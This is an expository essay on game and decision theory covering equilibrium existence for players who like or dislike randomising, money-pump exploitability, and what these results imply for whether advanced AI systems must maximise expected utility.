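A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if the players maximise expected utility and can randomise. The standard proof requires each player's set of best replies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Players who maximise expected utility meet this condition because they value a mixture of equally good strategies the same as each strategy in it. Players with quasi-concave preferences also meet it, since for them a mixture is never worse than the worse strategy in it. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium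 without Independence*, points out that John von Neumann's original theorem about two-player zero-sum games assumed no more than quasi-concavity.

If a player's preferences are strictly quasi-convex, a mixture of two equally good strategies is worse than either. When two strategies are both best replies, mixtures of them are not, so the set of best replies is not convex. The standard proof that a Nash equilibrium exists requires this set to be convex, so it fails here.

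### A game with no equilibrium

Crawford uses a two-by-two game to show that the equilibrium itself can disappear, not just the proof that one exists. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions, and Column pays Row the amount in the table.

| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | $4 | $0 |
| Row plays second action | $0 | $1 |

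Crawford uses letters for the prizes, so the dollar amounts here are only illustrative. Suppose Column maximises expected money, while Row is Buchak's risk-averse agent, with risk function f(p) = p² and utility equal to the number of dollars. If Column plays the first action with probability q, Row's first action scores 4q² and its second scores (1 − q)². The two scores are equal, at about 0.44, when q is 1/3. An even mixture of the two actions then gives Row a 1/6 chance of $4 and a 1/3 chance of $1, which scores only 0.33.

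Row does best with a single action, whatever q is. If Row plays its first action, Column plays its second. Row then prefers its second action, so Column moves to its first, and Row goes back to its first. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, although Column is willing to mix.

Games with two equal prizes are an exception. If both are $1 and Column mixes evenly, Row wins half the time whatever it does, so its dislike of mixing makes no difference. Crawford thinks such cases are extremely rare.

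Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, confirm this for players who value a high average payoff and dislike variance. If the payoffs of a two-player game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that these players have an equilibrium in which anyone randomises is zero. About one in eight random two-by-two games also has no equilibrium in single actions, so these players would have no equilibrium at all in those games. Scores based on mean and variance can violate stochastic dominance, but the same problem arises for Row in the example, whose preferences respect it.

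*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) finds a similar problem when each player cares about several goods. If a player's utility is a strictly quasi-convex function of the expected amounts of these goods, the player will mix only between actions that give the same expected amount of every good.

### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's remedy starts from the observation that Nash's definition makes players as uncertain about their own actions as their opponents are. A mixed strategy keeps Column uncertain about what Row will do, but Row doesn't need to be uncertain too.

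In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player assigns probabilities to the other's actions, and gives positive probability only to the other's best replies. In the example, Row assigns probability 1/3 to Column playing the first action, which makes Row's two actions equally good. Column assigns probability 1/5 to Row playing the first action, and so expects to lose 80 cents either way. Row picks an action without tossing a coin, and Column doesn't know which.

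Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players have continuous preferences and know the structure of the game. The proof replaces each player's preferences with quasi-concave ones, under which any mixture of strategies that reach a given level of satisfaction also reaches that level. The altered game has a Nash equilibrium by the standard theorem, and this is an equilibrium in beliefs of the original game. If the original preferences are already quasi-concave, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

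An outsider may have trouble telling from these beliefs that Row dislikes mixing. The equilibrium probabilities would also be 1/3 and 1/5 if Row instead maximised expected utility, with utility equal to the square root of the money.

The remedy leaves open how Row chooses. Nothing in Row's situation favours one action over the other, so Column's figure of 1/5 must come from elsewhere, such as experience with many different Rows. The players must also share beliefs. In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players must know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends their result to a large class of players who don't maximise expected utility.

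Researchers still use Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a result by Leclerc for a game in which Row has the payoffs in the table and Column wins 1 whenever Row gets nothing. If the players follow prospect theory, which weights probabilities and treats gains and losses differently, the game has no Nash equilibrium but does have an equilibrium in beliefs.

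### A player who likes mixing may not follow through

When players strictly prefer mixing, the equilibrium exists, but a player may not want to carry out their part of it. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) studies this problem together with the possibility that no equilibrium exists.

Suppose Row is now the agent with the product formula, who is indifferent between $40 for sure and a 40% chance of $100. Column still maximises expected money.

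| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays safe | Row $40, Column $2 | Row $40, Column $0 |
| Row plays risky | Row $100, Column $0 | Row $0, Column $3 |

In equilibrium, Row plays safe with probability 0.6, which makes Column indifferent because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Column plays left with probability 0.381, which makes that mixture Row's best. Row's mixture scores 0.172, compared with 0.160 for safe and 0.145 for risky.

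Row's toss selects the risky action four times in ten. If Row then ranks its options again, it will play safe instead. But if Row always plays safe, Column has a reason to play left every time, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

If a player's preferences are quasi-convex, a mixed strategy can be a best reply only if all the actions in it are equally good, so the player has no reason to disobey the toss. Quasi-concavity guarantees that an equilibrium exists. A player whose preferences have both properties satisfies betweenness and never strictly prefers to mix.

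### Three ways to model the moment after the toss

How the player ranks its actions after the coin lands determines whether the second guarantee is needed. Dekel and colleagues compare three models.

The first model uses Machina's idea that the risk already borne still counts. Disobeying the toss when it selects the risky action is then equivalent to having planned to play safe all along. That plan scores 0.160, less than the mixture's 0.172, so Row plays the risky action. Any reason to depart from an equilibrium strategy after the toss would also have been a reason not to choose that strategy, so players in this model always obey the toss, whatever their attitude to mixing.

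In the second model, from Karni and Safra, the player uses the same ranking before and after the toss. Players can avoid broken plans by considering only strategies they would carry out. In the example, Row can mix only if Column plays left exactly 40% of the time, since otherwise one action is better. When Column does so, Row's favourite mixture is even, not 60–40, and Column responds to an even mixture by always playing right. Row then plays safe, Column moves to left, and Row switches to risky. The restriction therefore leaves the game with no equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues trace the general problem to best replies that jump as the opponent's probabilities change, and they conclude that guaranteeing an equilibrium this way requires returning to betweenness.

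The third model follows Segal in dropping the reduction of compound lotteries. Row instead values each action's lottery at its certainty equivalent, and so no longer gains from tossing the coin. If Column plays left 40% of the time, both actions are worth $40, and Row is willing to play safe 60% of the time and to follow the result of the toss. Dekel and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists in every finite two-player game.

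The proof also assumes that each player thinks of its own toss as coming before the opponent's move, although the moves are simultaneous. If a player instead thinks of its toss as coming second, it first finds the certainty equivalent of its mixture against each action the opponent might take, and an equilibrium may not exist. Dekel and colleagues show that such a player's best replies are convex in every game only if it maximises expected utility. They leave open whether a weaker condition would guarantee an equilibrium.

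### The conflict with backward induction

The model built on Machina's idea seems the best for someone who wants to keep a strict preference for mixing, but it has a drawback when one player moves before another. Dekel and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 maximises expected utility and player 2 does not. The game has three equilibria, even though it has essentially perfect information and one might expect to solve it by working backwards from the last move. All three survive a standard test of whether they still make sense when players occasionally make mistakes.

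This can happen in a version with the cautious agent from earlier as player 2. That agent prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If player 1 stays out, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets nothing. If player 1 goes in, player 2 chooses between the sure $3,000 and the 80% gamble. Player 1 then gets 2 if player 2 takes the sure sum and 0 if player 2 gambles.

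In one equilibrium, found by backward induction, player 2 will take the sure $3,000, so player 1 goes in. In another, player 2 expects player 1 to stay out and plans to gamble if player 1 goes in by mistake. Viewed from the start of the game, player 2 is choosing between a tiny chance of $3,000 and a slightly smaller chance of $4,000, and prefers the second. Player 1 foresees the gamble and stays out. In the third equilibrium, player 1 goes in with probability 0.72 and player 2 mixes evenly between the sure $3,000 and the gamble.

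The second equilibrium is hard to accept. If player 1 goes in, player 2 can have $3,000 for certain, and would take it if offered this choice on its own. Player 2 gambles only because it still counts the outcome in which player 1 stayed out. The mother who counts her coin toss is remembering a chance event she arranged, whereas player 2 is remembering its own mistaken prediction about player 1. A defender of borne risk could try to treat the two cases differently, but would then need a rule for which missed branches still count.

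Player 2's switch between the sure sum and the gamble is enough to produce the first two equilibria, so the conflict doesn't require a strict preference for mixing.

### Handing the choice to a device

A player who likes mixing can avoid these questions by letting something else make the final move. Crawford assumes that players can commit to the result of a toss. Phade and Anantharam (2020) build this commitment into the game in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*. In a black-box strategy, a player sets the odds, and a machine or trusted third party draws an action and plays it without consulting the player again.

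In one example, Alice's first action has a 34% chance of $20,000 and her second has a 17% chance of $30,000. Under one version of prospect theory, these score about 969 and 932. Playing the second action one time in 17 scores about 1,023, because Alice gives a lot of weight to the resulting 1% chance of $30,000. If she tossed a coin herself and it selected the second action, she would switch to the first, which she can't do when a black box makes the choice for her.

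The device solves the problem of following through but doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because players with an inverted-S weighting function like some mixtures and dislike others. In one of Phade and Anantharam's games, Row never plays its second action when Column plays its own second action less than 34% of the time. Above that point, Row plays its second action at least 99.6% of the time. Column would mix only if Row were equally likely to play either action, so the game has no equilibrium. Phade and Anantharam guarantee an equilibrium by letting players be uncertain about how the others have set their devices.

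| What each player chooses | What the others know or believe | Does an equilibrium always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| An action | They know the action | No |
| An action | They have probabilities for it | Yes |
| The odds on a device | They know the odds | No |
| The odds on a device | They have probabilities for the odds | Yes |

The last row is in effect Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, since his players may also commit to a mixture.

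A player who dislikes mixing needs less from a third party. Brautbar and colleagues consider a mediator who draws an action for each player and recommends it privately, leaving the player free to refuse. Each player then chooses between definite actions and doesn't have to randomize. Such an equilibrium always exists when players have convex preference functions, as the paper's mean-variance players do. In some games it makes every player better off than any equilibrium in beliefs does.

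### Games between deliberate randomisers

In *Deliberate Randomization under Risk*, Loseto and Lucia (2023) study players who have several utility functions and judge each strategy by its lowest score. These players have quasi-concave preferences, so an equilibrium always exists. Loseto and Lucia call a mixed equilibrium strict if both players strictly prefer their mixtures to the actions in them. Expected utility theory rules out such equilibria. The players must again be able to commit to a randomizing device.

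Their main example is a coordination game. Two players get 3 and 1 if both choose the first option, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Under expected utility theory, this game has three equilibria. When each player has two particular utility functions, it has eleven, only one of which is strict. Loseto and Lucia suggest selecting the strict one, arguing that no other mixed equilibrium is efficient for the players' several utility functions. Without such a rule, the theory predicts very little about how people will play. The players in this example also compare raw expected utilities, so changing the scale of one function can change the equilibria, as it changed the cautious traveller's ranking.

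Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has no strict equilibrium. Because the only outcomes are winning and losing, all of a player's utility functions rank the actions the same way.

Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, gives players a different reason to mix. His players treat their own toss as less risky than the opponent's choice. If Row plays action i with probability pᵢ and Column plays action j with probability qⱼ, Row's score is

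Σⱼ qⱼ U(Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ is Row's payoff. Row averages over its own toss first and only then applies a concave function U to the risk that Column creates. Mixing is therefore a hedge against Column, much as a later coin toss was a hedge against an unknown urn.

This helps explain the results of a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs. Row won a prize that varied in size if both players chose the first action, and 1 if both chose the second. Column won 1 in the other cases. Standard theory predicts that Row plays each action half the time whatever the size of the varying prize, because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent between the two actions. But when that prize was 4 or 9, people playing Row chose the first action significantly more than half the time. If U(x) is proportional to x^0.6 for both players, Beggs's formula predicts 57% for a prize of 4. If the players are very risk-averse,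 it predicts less than half.

Beggs finds that in games like this one, the theory compares well with quantal response equilibrium, the leading model of players who make mistakes. It does less well in another set of games where risk matters less. The players also face the usual temptation to overrule the toss. With a prize of 4, the mixture scores about 0.94 for Row, while the two actions score about 0.75 and 0.67 on their own, so a Row that could overrule the toss would always play the first action.

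A later experiment gives these theories less support. In *Stable Randomisation* (2023), Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people answer the same question 20 times at once, both in games and in individual decisions. Those who randomised in one setting tended to do so in the others, and a sizeable share randomised everywhere, even when one option stochastically dominated the other. Most models that attribute mixing to preferences could not account for the results. A player who mixes in a game may therefore be acting on a general habit of mixing that does not depend on the game.

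## How much does exploitability prove?

An agent that likes mixing, looks ahead and accepts separability can end up paying a seller a dollar to keep a lottery it already holds. Some people conclude that the preference for mixing is defective, whether or not the agent ever meets such a seller. A weaker conclusion is that the preference has a practical disadvantage, which the agent can weigh against what it gains from mixing. Only the weaker conclusion depends much on how often anyone runs such a scheme.

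Economists have also used money pumps to predict which preferences exist. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives two versions of this argument. In one, agents with exploitable preferences go bankrupt and stop affecting the economy. In the other, people rarely make trades that impoverish them, so the preferences that lead to such trades must be rare too. Both assume that someone is able to offer the trades that exploit these preferences.

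### What an exploiter needs

The seller in Gustafsson's pump has to know the agent's preferences quite precisely. The agent with the product formula will pay at most about $1.79 to make the seller go away. If the seller asks for $2, the agent refuses, and the seller must drop the threat or carry it out. Carrying it out means giving $40 for a 39% chance of $100 if the coin lands heads, which loses the seller 50 cents on average. A seller who knows that the agent values the gamble at $39 can make the threat almost free by offering $39.01 instead.

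The seller also needs some control over timing, because the coin has to land before the gamble is resolved and while the agent can still trade.

Green's outsider also relies on surprise. Gustafsson's seller announces everything, but can exploit the agent only if the agent has no way to rule out the later offer.

Even when all of this is in place, the profit is small. Green's outsider makes $1.75 from the agent with the product formula, before subtracting the cost of finding that agent. A forum discussion, *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, suggests several reasons why such schemes seem rare, including that the conditions are too specific, the gains are too small to be worth the trouble, and people recognise the schemes and refuse to take part. These are guesses, but the first two are a good fit for the pumps against mixing.

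### When traders compete

The exploiter must also have no rivals. Laibson gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life, and so values an apple at $10 million. The mistake costs them nothing, because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If they believe that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

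The same thing happens to Green's pump. The outsider sold the agent a mixture for $41.75 and then bought back the gamble for $40. The mixture gives either $40 or a 40% chance of $100, so it costs only $40 on average to provide. If competition brings the price down to $40, the agent buys the mixture and keeps $1.75 in cash. Even if it still sells the gamble for $40 after the toss, it ends up with $41.75, the amount it started with.

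In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general result of this kind for agents whose tastes change over time. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. Laibson illustrates this with a consumer who has 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption on three successive days. The consumer always gives the present day twice the weight of each later day, but on the first day wrongly expects to give the second and third days equal weight once the second day comes.

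| | One trader with no rivals | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader leaves the consumer with less on every day. With competing traders, the second trade merely undoes the first.

According to Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, the theorem assumes that prices are fixed, that consumers know present and future prices, and that each day's consumption adds a separate term to a consumer's utility. Without that last assumption, a money pump can survive competition. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, an agent at first cares only about the third day. But the more money they carry into the second day, the less they will save for the third, so they do best to throw some money away.

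This assumption limits how far the theorem applies to mixing. Under expected utility theory, each outcome of a lottery adds its own separate term to the lottery's value, but for an agent that likes mixing, how much one outcome adds depends on what else the lottery might yield. Selden and Wei also state the theorem for a setting without lotteries. Competition defeats Green's pump in the $40 example, but the theorem doesn't show that it always will.

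Competition also doesn't guarantee that agents get what they want. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. Competitive trading takes them to 3, 2 and 1, which they rank lower on each of the three days, even though nobody has cheated them.

An agent that likes mixing can be in the same position. If several traders are ready to buy the gamble after heads, paying one of them to leave won't prevent the sale, so the agent pays nobody. But it will still sell the gamble when the coin lands heads, and so lose the mixture it ranked highest.

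These results weaken both of the economists' predictions. Competition can keep exploitable agents from going bankrupt, and Laibson and Yariv point out that the absence of money pumps does not distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones. *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004), adds that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if agents wrongly predict their own behaviour.

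### Would evolution remove such preferences?

*Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences* (von Widekind, 2005) shows that, even without exploiters, preferences that depart from expected utility theory need not earn less and die out. In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game, and each can see the other's preferences. They play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences, but the game's payoffs determine which preferences spread. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers with other preferences can earn more than the existing members.

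In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Two players who use the same strategy do best if each cooperates with probability two-thirds, which earns each of them about 3.67 on average.

Players who maximise expected utility can't sustain this. They mix only if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and then they are equally willing to cooperate every time. A newcomer that cooperates two-thirds of the time earns about 5.33 against a partner who always cooperates, so it can invade.

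Members of the stable population defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate exactly two-thirds of the time. Against someone who does, they are indifferent among all strategies that cooperate up to two-thirds of the time, and prefer these to cooperating more often. A newcomer facing such a partner can earn at most 3.67. No expected utility maximiser could have this ranking, because if a mixture of cooperating and defecting is as good as defecting, cooperating must be as good too.

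If players may have such preferences, every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a stable outcome. If all players must maximise expected utility, games whose best strategy is mixed typically have no stable outcome. The successful type in the prisoner's dilemma violates betweenness, but it doesn't strictly prefer mixing, because it likes defecting outright just as much as the mixture it plays. The model excludes players who dislike mixing, because their games might have no equilibrium.

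The result depends on players being able to see each other's preferences. If they can't, opponents treat every type the same, and von Widekind notes that the types that maximise their actual payoff should then do best. An exploiter also needs to know the agent's preferences, so the visibility that exposes an unusual agent to money pumps can also help it in games. Von Widekind's (2008) book, also called *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, includes a chapter on the "evolutionary extinction" of expected utility preferences.

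### Is one possible case enough?

A defender of money-pump arguments can accept all of this and still think the preference irrational, since Gustafsson's test requires only one possible situation in which the agent pays for what it could have kept for free. Avoiding traders who would exploit them doesn't make someone with cyclic preferences more rational.

Even if any preference is costly in some possible situation, a money pump is different because its victims could have kept their money by turning down every offer. If an eccentric fined everyone who refused to toss coins, expected utility maximisers would lose money, but they would never have had that option. *Money-Pump Arguments* responds to the objection that some infinite series of offers can exploit even an expected utility maximiser, arguing that such an agent escapes if it uses foresight.

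If one possible case of exploitation is enough to show a defect, the size of the loss doesn't matter. Gustafsson extends the money pump for cyclic preferences until the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep what it has, whereas the agent with the product formula would pay at most $1.79 in its own pump. These losses are very different in practice, however, and an agent that enjoys mixing might reasonably accept the smaller one.

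Appealing to possible cases answers the objection that exploiters are rare, but it doesn't strengthen the argument's other premises. An agent that rejects separability doesn't pay, however many possible sellers there are. The stronger conclusion therefore depends on whether rationality requires separability, which a defender of money-pump arguments has to establish by some other argument.

### Must advanced AI systems maximise expected utility?

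These arguments have become important in discussions of artificial intelligence. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, asks why the academic popularity of expected utility theory would matter to an AI system. The usual answer is that a system violating the axioms can lose money or other resources for nothing. On this argument, developers will work hard to make their systems competent, so sufficiently advanced ones will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximise expected utility.

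This argument is a prediction, so it depends on the practical claim about exploitability. A seller who could exist but doesn't puts no pressure on a system during its development. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls Gustafsson's argument the most extensive of its kind, but that argument concerns what rationality requires. Someone could accept it and still doubt that real systems will meet the requirement.

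Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable costs and only limited benefits. The benefits are limited because satisfying the axioms protects a system from money pumps but not from fraud, threats or better-informed traders. A preference for mixing shows one of the costs. Suppose the agent with the product formula builds a successor that trades on its behalf and maximises expected utility. If the successor also values the 40% chance of $100 at $40, it will refuse to pay $41 for a coin toss between that chance and a sure $40, although the original agent values the toss at $41.75. The original agent therefore misses a trade it wanted, in order to avoid a loss that might never happen.

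Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms. They begin with completeness, because Gustafsson uses it in arguing for the other axioms. Elliott Thornley had pointed out that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, the same rule that protected the undecided traveller. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this also gives a strong reason to doubt separability.

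Criticizing completeness does little to defend an agent that likes mixing, because Gustafsson's pump against such an agent need not assume completeness. Thornley's rule doesn't reliably protect the agent either. In Gustafsson's pump, an agent that refuses to pay the $1 has turned down a lottery that scores 0.167. After heads, the rule forbids it to accept $40, which scores only 0.160, so it keeps the gamble and gets its mixture. But if the seller reverses the arrangement, the agent gets $40 after heads unless it asks for the gamble. The gamble scores only 0.152, so the rule forbids asking for it, and the agent loses the mixture. The agent can't identify which option completes its plan by using a rule that compares single options. It has to take into account the branch that didn't occur, as Machina proposed.

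Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Laibson and Yariv, and von Widekind's book, as evidence that preferences outside expected utility theory can survive. Both works support that general claim, but they are weaker evidence that a strict preference for mixing can survive. Laibson and Yariv's theorem assumes a kind of additivity that such a preference lacks, and the successful type in von Widekind's prisoner's dilemma doesn't have the preference.

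The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues more directly that an agent can violate independence without being exploitable. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians found they could drop without contradiction. It mistakenly claims that a sophisticated chooser is immune to money pumps because it never makes a plan that it will later abandon, but such an agent pays the $1 in Gustafsson's pump. Its argument is stronger for resolute choosers, which keep to their plans and don't pay. It adds that work on updateless agents also supports its conclusion, since the agents with the least reason to change how they decide may be ones that violate independence.

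If so, pressure to avoid exploitation needn't push AI systems towards expected utility theory. A system that can easily bind itself, for instance by giving its final choice to a program it can't interrupt, could keep its preference for mixing and lose nothing to the seller.

Computation may be a more serious obstacle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. Dropping independence doesn't remove this difficulty and may make it worse, since an agent that likes mixing has to compare whole plans instead of solving a decision tree one choice at a time.
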